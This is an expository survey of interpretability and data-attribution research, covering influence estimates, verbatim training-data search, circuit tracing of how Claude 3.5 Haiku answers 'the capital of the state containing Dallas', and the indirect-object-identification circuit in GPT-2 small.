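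Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approximation to compare answers to factual questions with answers to reasoning questions. For two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on each model's answers to 40 questions of each kind. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

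For factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents: 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The 5 million documents did contain answers to steps of many of the arithmetic problems, but the documents with those answers did not rank highly.

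The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often described the method, for example with a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned procedures from worked examples and were not looking up stored answers. They don't deny that reasoning can depend on how often similar problems occur in training.

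The inference is plausible, but their sample was a small part of the training text, and they acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents it missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

Both studies also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their results help explain why the original text predictor could produce an answer, but are less useful for explaining why the finished assistant gave it.

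### Finding the same words

Searching the training text for the words of the answer is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The speed comes from sorting in advance. An index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. The search then runs as follows:

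1. Starting from each token of the answer, find the longest stretch that occurs verbatim in the training text.
2. Keep the stretches with the most unusual wording, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and answer.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those words in several training documents. In another, the model solved a combinatorics competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the training data.

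Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that such a match caused the answer. The model might well have written the Space Needle sentence without the page shown, since other pages contain it too. A document can also influence an answer without matching its text. The JavaScript function need not share a sentence with the answer to a slope question, and Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to factual questions in influential documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. An exact search can also miss copied code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on 7-token pieces of code but poorly on pieces longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match.

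### Matching, estimated influence and retraining

The only direct way to test whether a training document influenced an answer is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changes. It is easy to confuse a change found this way with a match between the document and the answer, or with a formula's estimate of the document's influence.

Some of the field's benchmarks have blurred the distinction between the first two. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced another way of estimating influence, describes a test that gives a method credit for retrieving training abstracts that state the same fact as the model's answer. A search engine may pass this test without any information about the model, because the test measures how well a method finds relevant text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results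 by shared words, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that distinguishes finding a matching document from finding one that influenced the model. They planted copies of mathematics problems in the text used to fine-tune (further train) a small model. The resulting models solved 82% to 90% of the planted problems, but had apparently failed to memorise the rest. A method based on text similarity found the planted copy for 90% of the memorised problems and 94% of the others, so its success did not depend on whether the model had learned from the copy.

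Their own method, also called STRIDE, estimates influence from activations. The researchers divide the training documents into hundreds of overlapping groups. For each group, they fit a small adjustment to the model's activations that imitates training on that group, then measure how the adjustment changes the probability of the answer. If only a few documents matter, the researchers can identify them by comparing the results across groups, much as a laboratory can find a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

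This assumes that only a few documents matter to an answer. By their calculation, a thousand groups are enough for 11.4 million documents when about 50 documents matter. Dagli and colleagues report evidence that influence is concentrated in this way, but Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages accounted for only 12% to 52% of the positive influence on an answer.

Some of STRIDE's individual results look doubtful too. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model was given the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" and continued "not be shut down". STRIDE ranked a guide for federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown as the most influential training text. The guide may have affected the model, but the shared word could also explain the ranking, and nobody retrained the model without the guide to check.

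### How well the estimates agree with retraining

Researchers usually use the *linear datamodeling score* to measure how well an attribution method's predictions agree with the results of retraining. They remove a random set of training examples, retrain the model, and record its loss on a chosen text. They repeat this with many random sets, then compare the order of the true losses with the order the method predicted. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

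*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained nearly perfect scores by computing influence exactly. It works backwards through the whole training run, from the final answer to the first step. At each step, it calculates how counting each example slightly more would have changed the model's weights and therefore the answer. It then adds up these effects to get each example's influence on that answer.

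| Method | Training | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning a model of 2 billion weights, 1% of examples removed | 0.97 |
| EK-FAC and TRAK | Same | No better than chance |
| STRIDE | Pretraining models of 0.3 to 1.4 billion weights | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| LoGRA, an influence estimate | Same | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| TF-IDF, a word-matching formula | Same | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The first two rows and the last three come from different experiments, so the table does not show that MAGIC would beat STRIDE in pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict general text. The best pretraining result is weak, since a rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks.

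The failure of EK-FAC matters for the earlier findings because Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both relied on it. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the adjusted-model calculation described above, not against retraining, which would have taken too much computation. Ruis and colleagues did run a retraining test, but on fine-tuning data. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This result is compatible with EK-FAC's failure, because a method may identify some important examples and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing a random 1%.

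Most attribution methods predict the average over many retrained models, because a model's answers vary when it is retrained with new random starting weights, even on identical text. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so any difference comes from the missing data. Their result therefore applies to one particular model, which is what an explanation of one output needs.

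Explaining one answer this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes in the data have smooth effects, and its accuracy declines as researchers remove more of the data. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many answers. They run the backward calculation on a few combinations of answers and use the results to estimate the influences on each answer. Their largest language model had 92 million weights and was trained on simple stories.

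Practical success is weak evidence that an attribution is right. Dagli and colleagues also used several methods to choose fine-tuning examples. STRIDE's choices led to an average task score of 49.7, compared with 43.0 for random choices, but TF-IDF reached 49.5 by matching words. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, because the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. An attribution can explain an answer only if its causal claim is true.

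*Under the Influence* (2026) tests that claim for pretraining with a cleaner experiment. It compares a model trained on a base collection plus documents that have a chosen property with a model trained on the base collection alone. If only the first model learns the property, the added documents must be the source, and an influence function should rank them highly. According to the paper, earlier pretraining studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents had the relevant property. A document might score highly because of another feature that tends to accompany that property. Ruis and colleagues did read many of their top documents, but they also found that the formatting of the reasoning steps seemed to explain some of their correlations.

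### When the training data is secret

All the research in this section depends on access to the training text. Liu and colleagues could build their search tool because the OLMo data is public, and they note that others can use it only with a model's full training data. Ruis and colleagues worked with Cohere's private data. They published their questions and some of the influential documents, but outsiders cannot repeat the ranking or check what the sample left out.

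Publishing the weights helps outsiders only a little. They can compute the gradient for any document, but they can't tell whether the model was trained on it. They can't retrain the model without that document either, and the exact method also requires the order of the examples and the other details of the training run. If the training data is secret, outsiders therefore can't establish any of the three claims, even the simple one that an answer matches something in the training text.

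Outside researchers can run the tests on open models and hope the results carry over, but this is risky because small and large models differ sharply. Grosse and colleagues had the same problem inside a company. Many of the answers they studied came from an assistant larger than any of the four models they analysed, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it.

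## Tracing one answer: how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas"

Someone who has a model's weights can trace an answer through the model without knowing which training documents shaped it. A team at Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

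"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Haiku completes it with "Austin". The question is whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or relies on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single MLP neuron, the obvious unit to examine, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. If a neuron is active on the Dallas prompt but also on French verbs and computer code, we can learn little from its activity about how the model reached "Austin".

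Many researchers therefore look for better units. One tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable. But a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the model, not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses *transcoders* instead. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to imitate its output, again with only a few features active at a time.

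### Imitating the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The activation of feature *i* is

*a*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x*)

Here *x* is the model's vector at one token position as it enters the feature's layer, and *e*ᵢ is a list of learned weights that determines what the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The transcoder then imitates the output of MLP layer *m* with the sum

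*ŷ*ₘ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢₘ

over all features in layers up to and including *m*. The vector *d*ᵢₘ is what feature *i* adds at layer *m* for each unit of its activation. Training adjusts the *e* and *d* vectors to minimise

*L* = Σₘ ‖*ŷ*ₘ − *y*ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*a*ᵢ)

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the imitation and the true MLP outputs *y*ₘ. The second part penalises active features. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the loss and a strongly active one adds about λ. The factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the combined size of the feature's output vectors, prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the vectors. The researchers choose *c* and λ, and a higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation.

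Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for two models. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The largest for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI models.

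### From the imitation to a graph

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which is a rather poor substitute for the original. With the largest 18L transcoder, its most probable next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones that it predicted with more than 80% confidence.) An error in an early layer changes the input to later layers, so errors can accumulate.

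For any single prompt, however, the researchers can make the match exact. They run the original model on the prompt, record its activations, and make two changes to the replacement model:

- They add *error nodes*. At each layer and token position, an error node supplies the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's imitation. It has no inputs and nobody can interpret it.
- They *freeze* the attention patterns, meaning the shares that each attention head gives to earlier positions, at their values from the original run. They do the same with the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep them at a steady scale.

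The result is a *local replacement model*, which is valid for that one prompt. Everything between one feature and the next now consists of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding, so the researchers can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target *t* is the *edge weight*

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. To find *w*, the researchers add up every route from *s* to *t* that does not pass through another feature. Some routes stay within one token position, and others run through attention heads, with their frozen shares.

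Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, so the edge between them has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3, and the feature is active if its threshold is below 3. These numbers are invented, but the edges into a feature in a real graph also add up to its input.

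An attribution graph contains all such edges for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens with their logits.

### Adding up influence

An edge weight measures only a direct effect, so it leaves out what "Texas" contributes to the output through "say Austin". To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and divide those entering each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path from one node to another and add up the results for all the paths.

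Here is a toy graph with invented shares:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 0.5 from "say Austin", 0.3 from "Texas", 0.2 from "Dallas" |
| "say Austin" | 1.0 from "Texas" |
| "Texas" | 1.0 from "Dallas" |

"Texas" has a direct share of 0.3 in the output. It also supplies all the input to "say Austin", which has a share of 0.5, so the indirect path adds 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The influence of "Texas" is therefore 0.8. The same calculation for every node gives:

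| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| "Texas" | 0.3 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | – | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" | 0.2 | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

If *A* is the table of shares written as a matrix, then *A*² contains the two-step paths, *A*³ the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

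where *I* is the identity matrix. The closed form on the right spares the computer from listing the paths, of which a real graph has far too many.

In the toy graph, "Texas" lies on 80% of the weighted paths from "Dallas" to the output, and the shortcut accounts for the other 20%. Influence measures a share of paths, so ablating "Texas" would not necessarily make "Austin" 80% less probable. Because the calculation drops minus signs, a feature that suppresses "Austin" can score as highly as one that promotes it.

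Error nodes reduce the influence that we can trace back to the prompt. Suppose that half the input to "say Austin" came from an error node. The influence of "Texas" would fall to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and that of "Dallas" to 0.75. The remaining 0.25 would start at the error node. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that starts from the prompt's tokens the *replacement score*, which here would be 0.75. Their *completeness score* measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node, so a path can still count in part even if it eventually leads back to an error.

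### Pruning and grouping by hand

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the most influential ones, which together account for about 80% of it, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. Pruning also removes part of the explanation. On one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

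A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people simplify it by hand. They read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group features that seem to play the same role into a *supernode*. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

The labels are approximate. One feature in the Dallas graph's "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features avoids this problem when explaining a single prompt, but it makes it harder to study whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts, since each may activate a different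 subset of the group.

### The graph for Dallas

Haiku's graph contains a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and by activating "say Austin" features.

But the graph also has positive edges that go straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning, which coexists with a shortcut. So the two explanations of "Austin" were not really alternatives. (Another feature, near the end of the model, lowers the logit of "Austin" in places where it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure.)

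The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

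In the most persuasive test, the team swapped the model's "Texas" features for "California" ones. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features in the position that "Texas" had occupied. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model with only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have no way to produce that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

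The swap shows that the "Texas" features can determine which capital Haiku names. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to the original answer, because the interventions were stronger than anything that happens in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero was often not enough to change an output, so they had to use negative values, and that they often added new features at well above their usual strength. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Haiku might therefore still have answered "Austin" through the shortcut if the "Texas" features had merely been absent.

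### How much the method captures

The published measurements come from two different models, and some of them from very few prompts:

| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model's top token matches the original's | 18L | 50% of test prompts |
| Normalised error in imitating the MLP outputs | 18L | 11.5% |
| The same | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness score of one example graph | 18L | 0.80 |
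| Replacement score of the same graph | 18L | 0.61 |
| Correlation between influence and the effect of ablation | Not specified | 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Prompts on which the graph gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

The example graph is for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". About 39% of the influence on that output starts at error nodes. Haiku's transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error of 18L's, so 18L's scores do not measure how complete the Dallas graph is.

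To obtain the correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each of 20 graphs, measured how much downstream features changed, and compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking that the influence scores predicted. Features with high influence mostly had large effects, so the scores are a reasonable guide to which experiments are worth running. In a related test, influence predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edge weights did.

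The figure of a quarter is a rough estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, who say their published cases are a biased sample of successes. The method failed badly on one prompt, a request for password-stealing software disguised by scrambling its letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

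An attribution graph can also miss a feature whose inactivity matters. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for well-known names suppress them. If Haiku gives a made-up answer about a half-familiar name, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph normally shows only active features.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

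The local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output exactly because its error nodes add whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is no evidence that the replacement's mechanism is right. If none of the transcoder's features were ever active, the error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The graph would still lead to the correct logit for "Austin" without explaining anything about what those layers did.

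A graph can show the wrong mechanism even when there is no reconstruction error, and this is harder to recognise than a graph full of error nodes. Suppose that in the original model, component A activates B, B activates C, and all three are active together throughout the transcoder's training text. The transcoder could then learn a single feature that detects A and supplies the outputs of both B and C. It would match the model perfectly on that text, but its graph would have no step from B to C. If a researcher suppressed B in the original model, C would switch off too, which the graph would not predict.

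Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer. With the cross-layer transcoder, the chain was reduced to features in the first layer, and the graph no longer showed the mutual reinforcement. This simpler graph is easier to read, but if the original model does contain the reinforcement, the graph is wrong to omit it.

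They call this property *mechanistic faithfulness* and tested it by making the same small change in the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

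Interventions on the original model are the best remedy, but some test very little. Suppose a graph shows A raising B, B raising C, and C raising the output. With attention frozen, inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, because the experiment measures the same linear effect that the researchers used to compute the edge from A to B. Only the later changes, in C and the output, could prove the graph wrong. Some of the agreement behind the 0.72 correlation may be automatic in this way. In the Dallas case, the drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is weaker evidence than the change in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the output as the most important check.

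### The missing explanation of attention

Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graph can show that information from "Dallas" reached the end of the prompt but not why the attention heads moved it there. This gap may be small for the Dallas question, but it includes most of what needs explaining for other prompts.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is true but unhelpful. The likely mechanism is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and copies whatever followed it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, without showing how the model identified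 1945 as correct.

They also outline a way to fill the gap. A head's share for a position depends on the product *q*·*k* of a query vector and a key vector. Each vector is a sum of contributions from features, so the product splits into one term for each pair:

*q*·*k* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ

One term might then measure how much a feature for "a state is needed here" on the query side and a "Dallas" feature on the key side jointly increase attention. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 235 active features at each of two positions can give about 55,000 pairs for every head. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect, in which case examining them one at a time could be misleading.

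Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, added an extension by the group OpenMOSS that replaces both attention and MLP layers with interpretable parts, and published a new version of the Dallas graph that includes attention. Anthropic researchers also continued to study attention heads more directly, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads.

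### Repeating the experiment with open tools

Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Haiku because Anthropic has not published the model's weights. But it has released open-source software for making attribution graphs, which other groups have used on open models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how anyone can generate a graph on Neuronpedia's website and then intervene on its features.

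Lin repeats the Dallas test, presumably on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Inhibiting the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", as if the model had stopped after the first step. Inhibiting the "Texas" group gave "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a "California" feature gave "Sacramento". Lin calls these results strong evidence for the two-step account, but not proof.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later jointly replicated and extended the method. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, including a comparison of eleven types of transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* confirms that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little human guidance. It also reports hints that these transcoders may divide up a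 mechanism differently from other sparse methods, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to read the graph's steps as the model's own.

Training the transcoders has become easier too. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software that trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. For that model and GPT-2, it reports graphs with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, though the graphs still freeze attention. These scores are higher than those of 18L's example graph, but the models and prompts differ, so the newer transcoders may not be better.

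### The same task in ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the Dallas question without training a transcoder. It disputes the assumption behind the analysis above, that neurons are too hard to interpret.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Some used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons and found transcoder features better on every measure, but they kept only the neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues note that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which is to use the same tracing method with ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features.

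They score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output would change with it:

score(*v*) = *v* × ∂*m*/∂*v*

For the Dallas question, *m* is the sum of the five highest logits. To keep the scores consistent from layer to layer, the calculation freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear steps, much as Anthropic's method does. In current models, a neuron's value is the product of two sums, which this kind of calculation counts twice. If the two sums are 3 and 4, the neuron's value is 12, but multiplying each sum by its rate of change gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the result.

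They first tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". To measure a circuit's *faithfulness*, they ablated every neuron outside it, setting each to its average value, and checked how much of the preference remained. If the full model prefers "have" by 5 logits, the circuit alone by 4.5, and the model with everything ablated by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit, which should destroy the preference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

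For the Dallas question, they used a version of the same model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The method found 257 neurons with high scores, and the researchers chose 23 of them by hand, using automatically written descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The descriptions also show why people avoid explaining models in terms of neurons. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un".

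The groups nevertheless had the expected effects. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. They also tested a single neuron in layer 23, which responds to "is" in sentences about capitals, on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, changing this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

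Working with neurons removes one source of error because neurons are parts of the model, not an imitation of it. The trace therefore has no error nodes and doesn't depend on a transcoder, which could have learned a different mechanism. But the method doesn't explain attention, and 257 neurons are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

The match with Haiku's groups is also not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues set out to replicate the Anthropic study and knew its categories when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. The interventions are better evidence, because intervening on a badly chosen "Texas" group would be unlikely to change "Austin" to the capital of another state.

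## Whether a trace holds for other prompts: the task of naming the right person

The Dallas graph explains one answer to one prompt, and the Anthropic team had to make a second graph when they changed "Dallas" to "Oakland". Much of the research on whether an explanation carries over from one prompt to another uses a simpler task, finishing sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

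The sentence should end in "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. It is convenient because only two names are plausible, and a simple rule gives the right one: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had yet reverse-engineered a natural behaviour of a language model end to end on this scale. As an explanation, the circuit they found is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use it to test their methods.

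### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For each prompt they measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They then worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a narrower form of activation patching. For one head at a time, they replaced only what the head sends directly to a chosen target. They took the replacement from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in that version, so it lacks the information the rule needs. If the replacement lowered the logit difference, the head had been sending the target something useful. They first looked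 for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

The circuit has 26 heads. In the order in which the model runs, the main steps are:

1. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and *induction heads* attend to "went". Both record that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred.
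3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. They add it to the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
4. Three *name mover heads*, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

There are also two *negative name mover heads*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge.

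Separate experiments support some of these roles. When the researchers fed each name mover the vector for a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, and very little about which name it was. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had little effect.

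### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them had mostly copied the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads arise from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Someone who had only ablated the name movers would have concluded that they barely matter. The backup heads also make the circuit harder to define, because the heads that produce "Mary" after an ablation are partly different from those that produced it before.

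### What a faithfulness of 87% means

Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit by setting it to its average value over three-name sentences from the same template. This reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

Because the averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, the circuit accounts for the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" but not for its choosing a name in the first place. The researchers also left the MLP layers intact, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is ablated. The 87% is an average over prompts from 15 templates, so it does not show that the model used all 26 heads on any one sentence.

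A circuit can also be faithful and still leave out heads that matter. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it came within about 0.1 logits of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. They did agree when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups of heads, but when the researchers searched for the sets that would cause the most disagreement, the gap reached 3.09 logits, almost as large as the behaviour they were trying to explain.

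The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new prompts. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Inserting a sentence about John instead caused no such errors. However, the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis did not cover. The general rule carried over to the new prompts better than the detailed account of the heads.

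### Tracing each prompt separately

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing each prompt on its own. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model. It starts from a head that attends strongly from one token to another and looks for what caused it to do so:

1. Split the output of every earlier component along the directions that the head can read, of which each head in GPT-2 small has 64. What one component writes in one direction is a *signal*.
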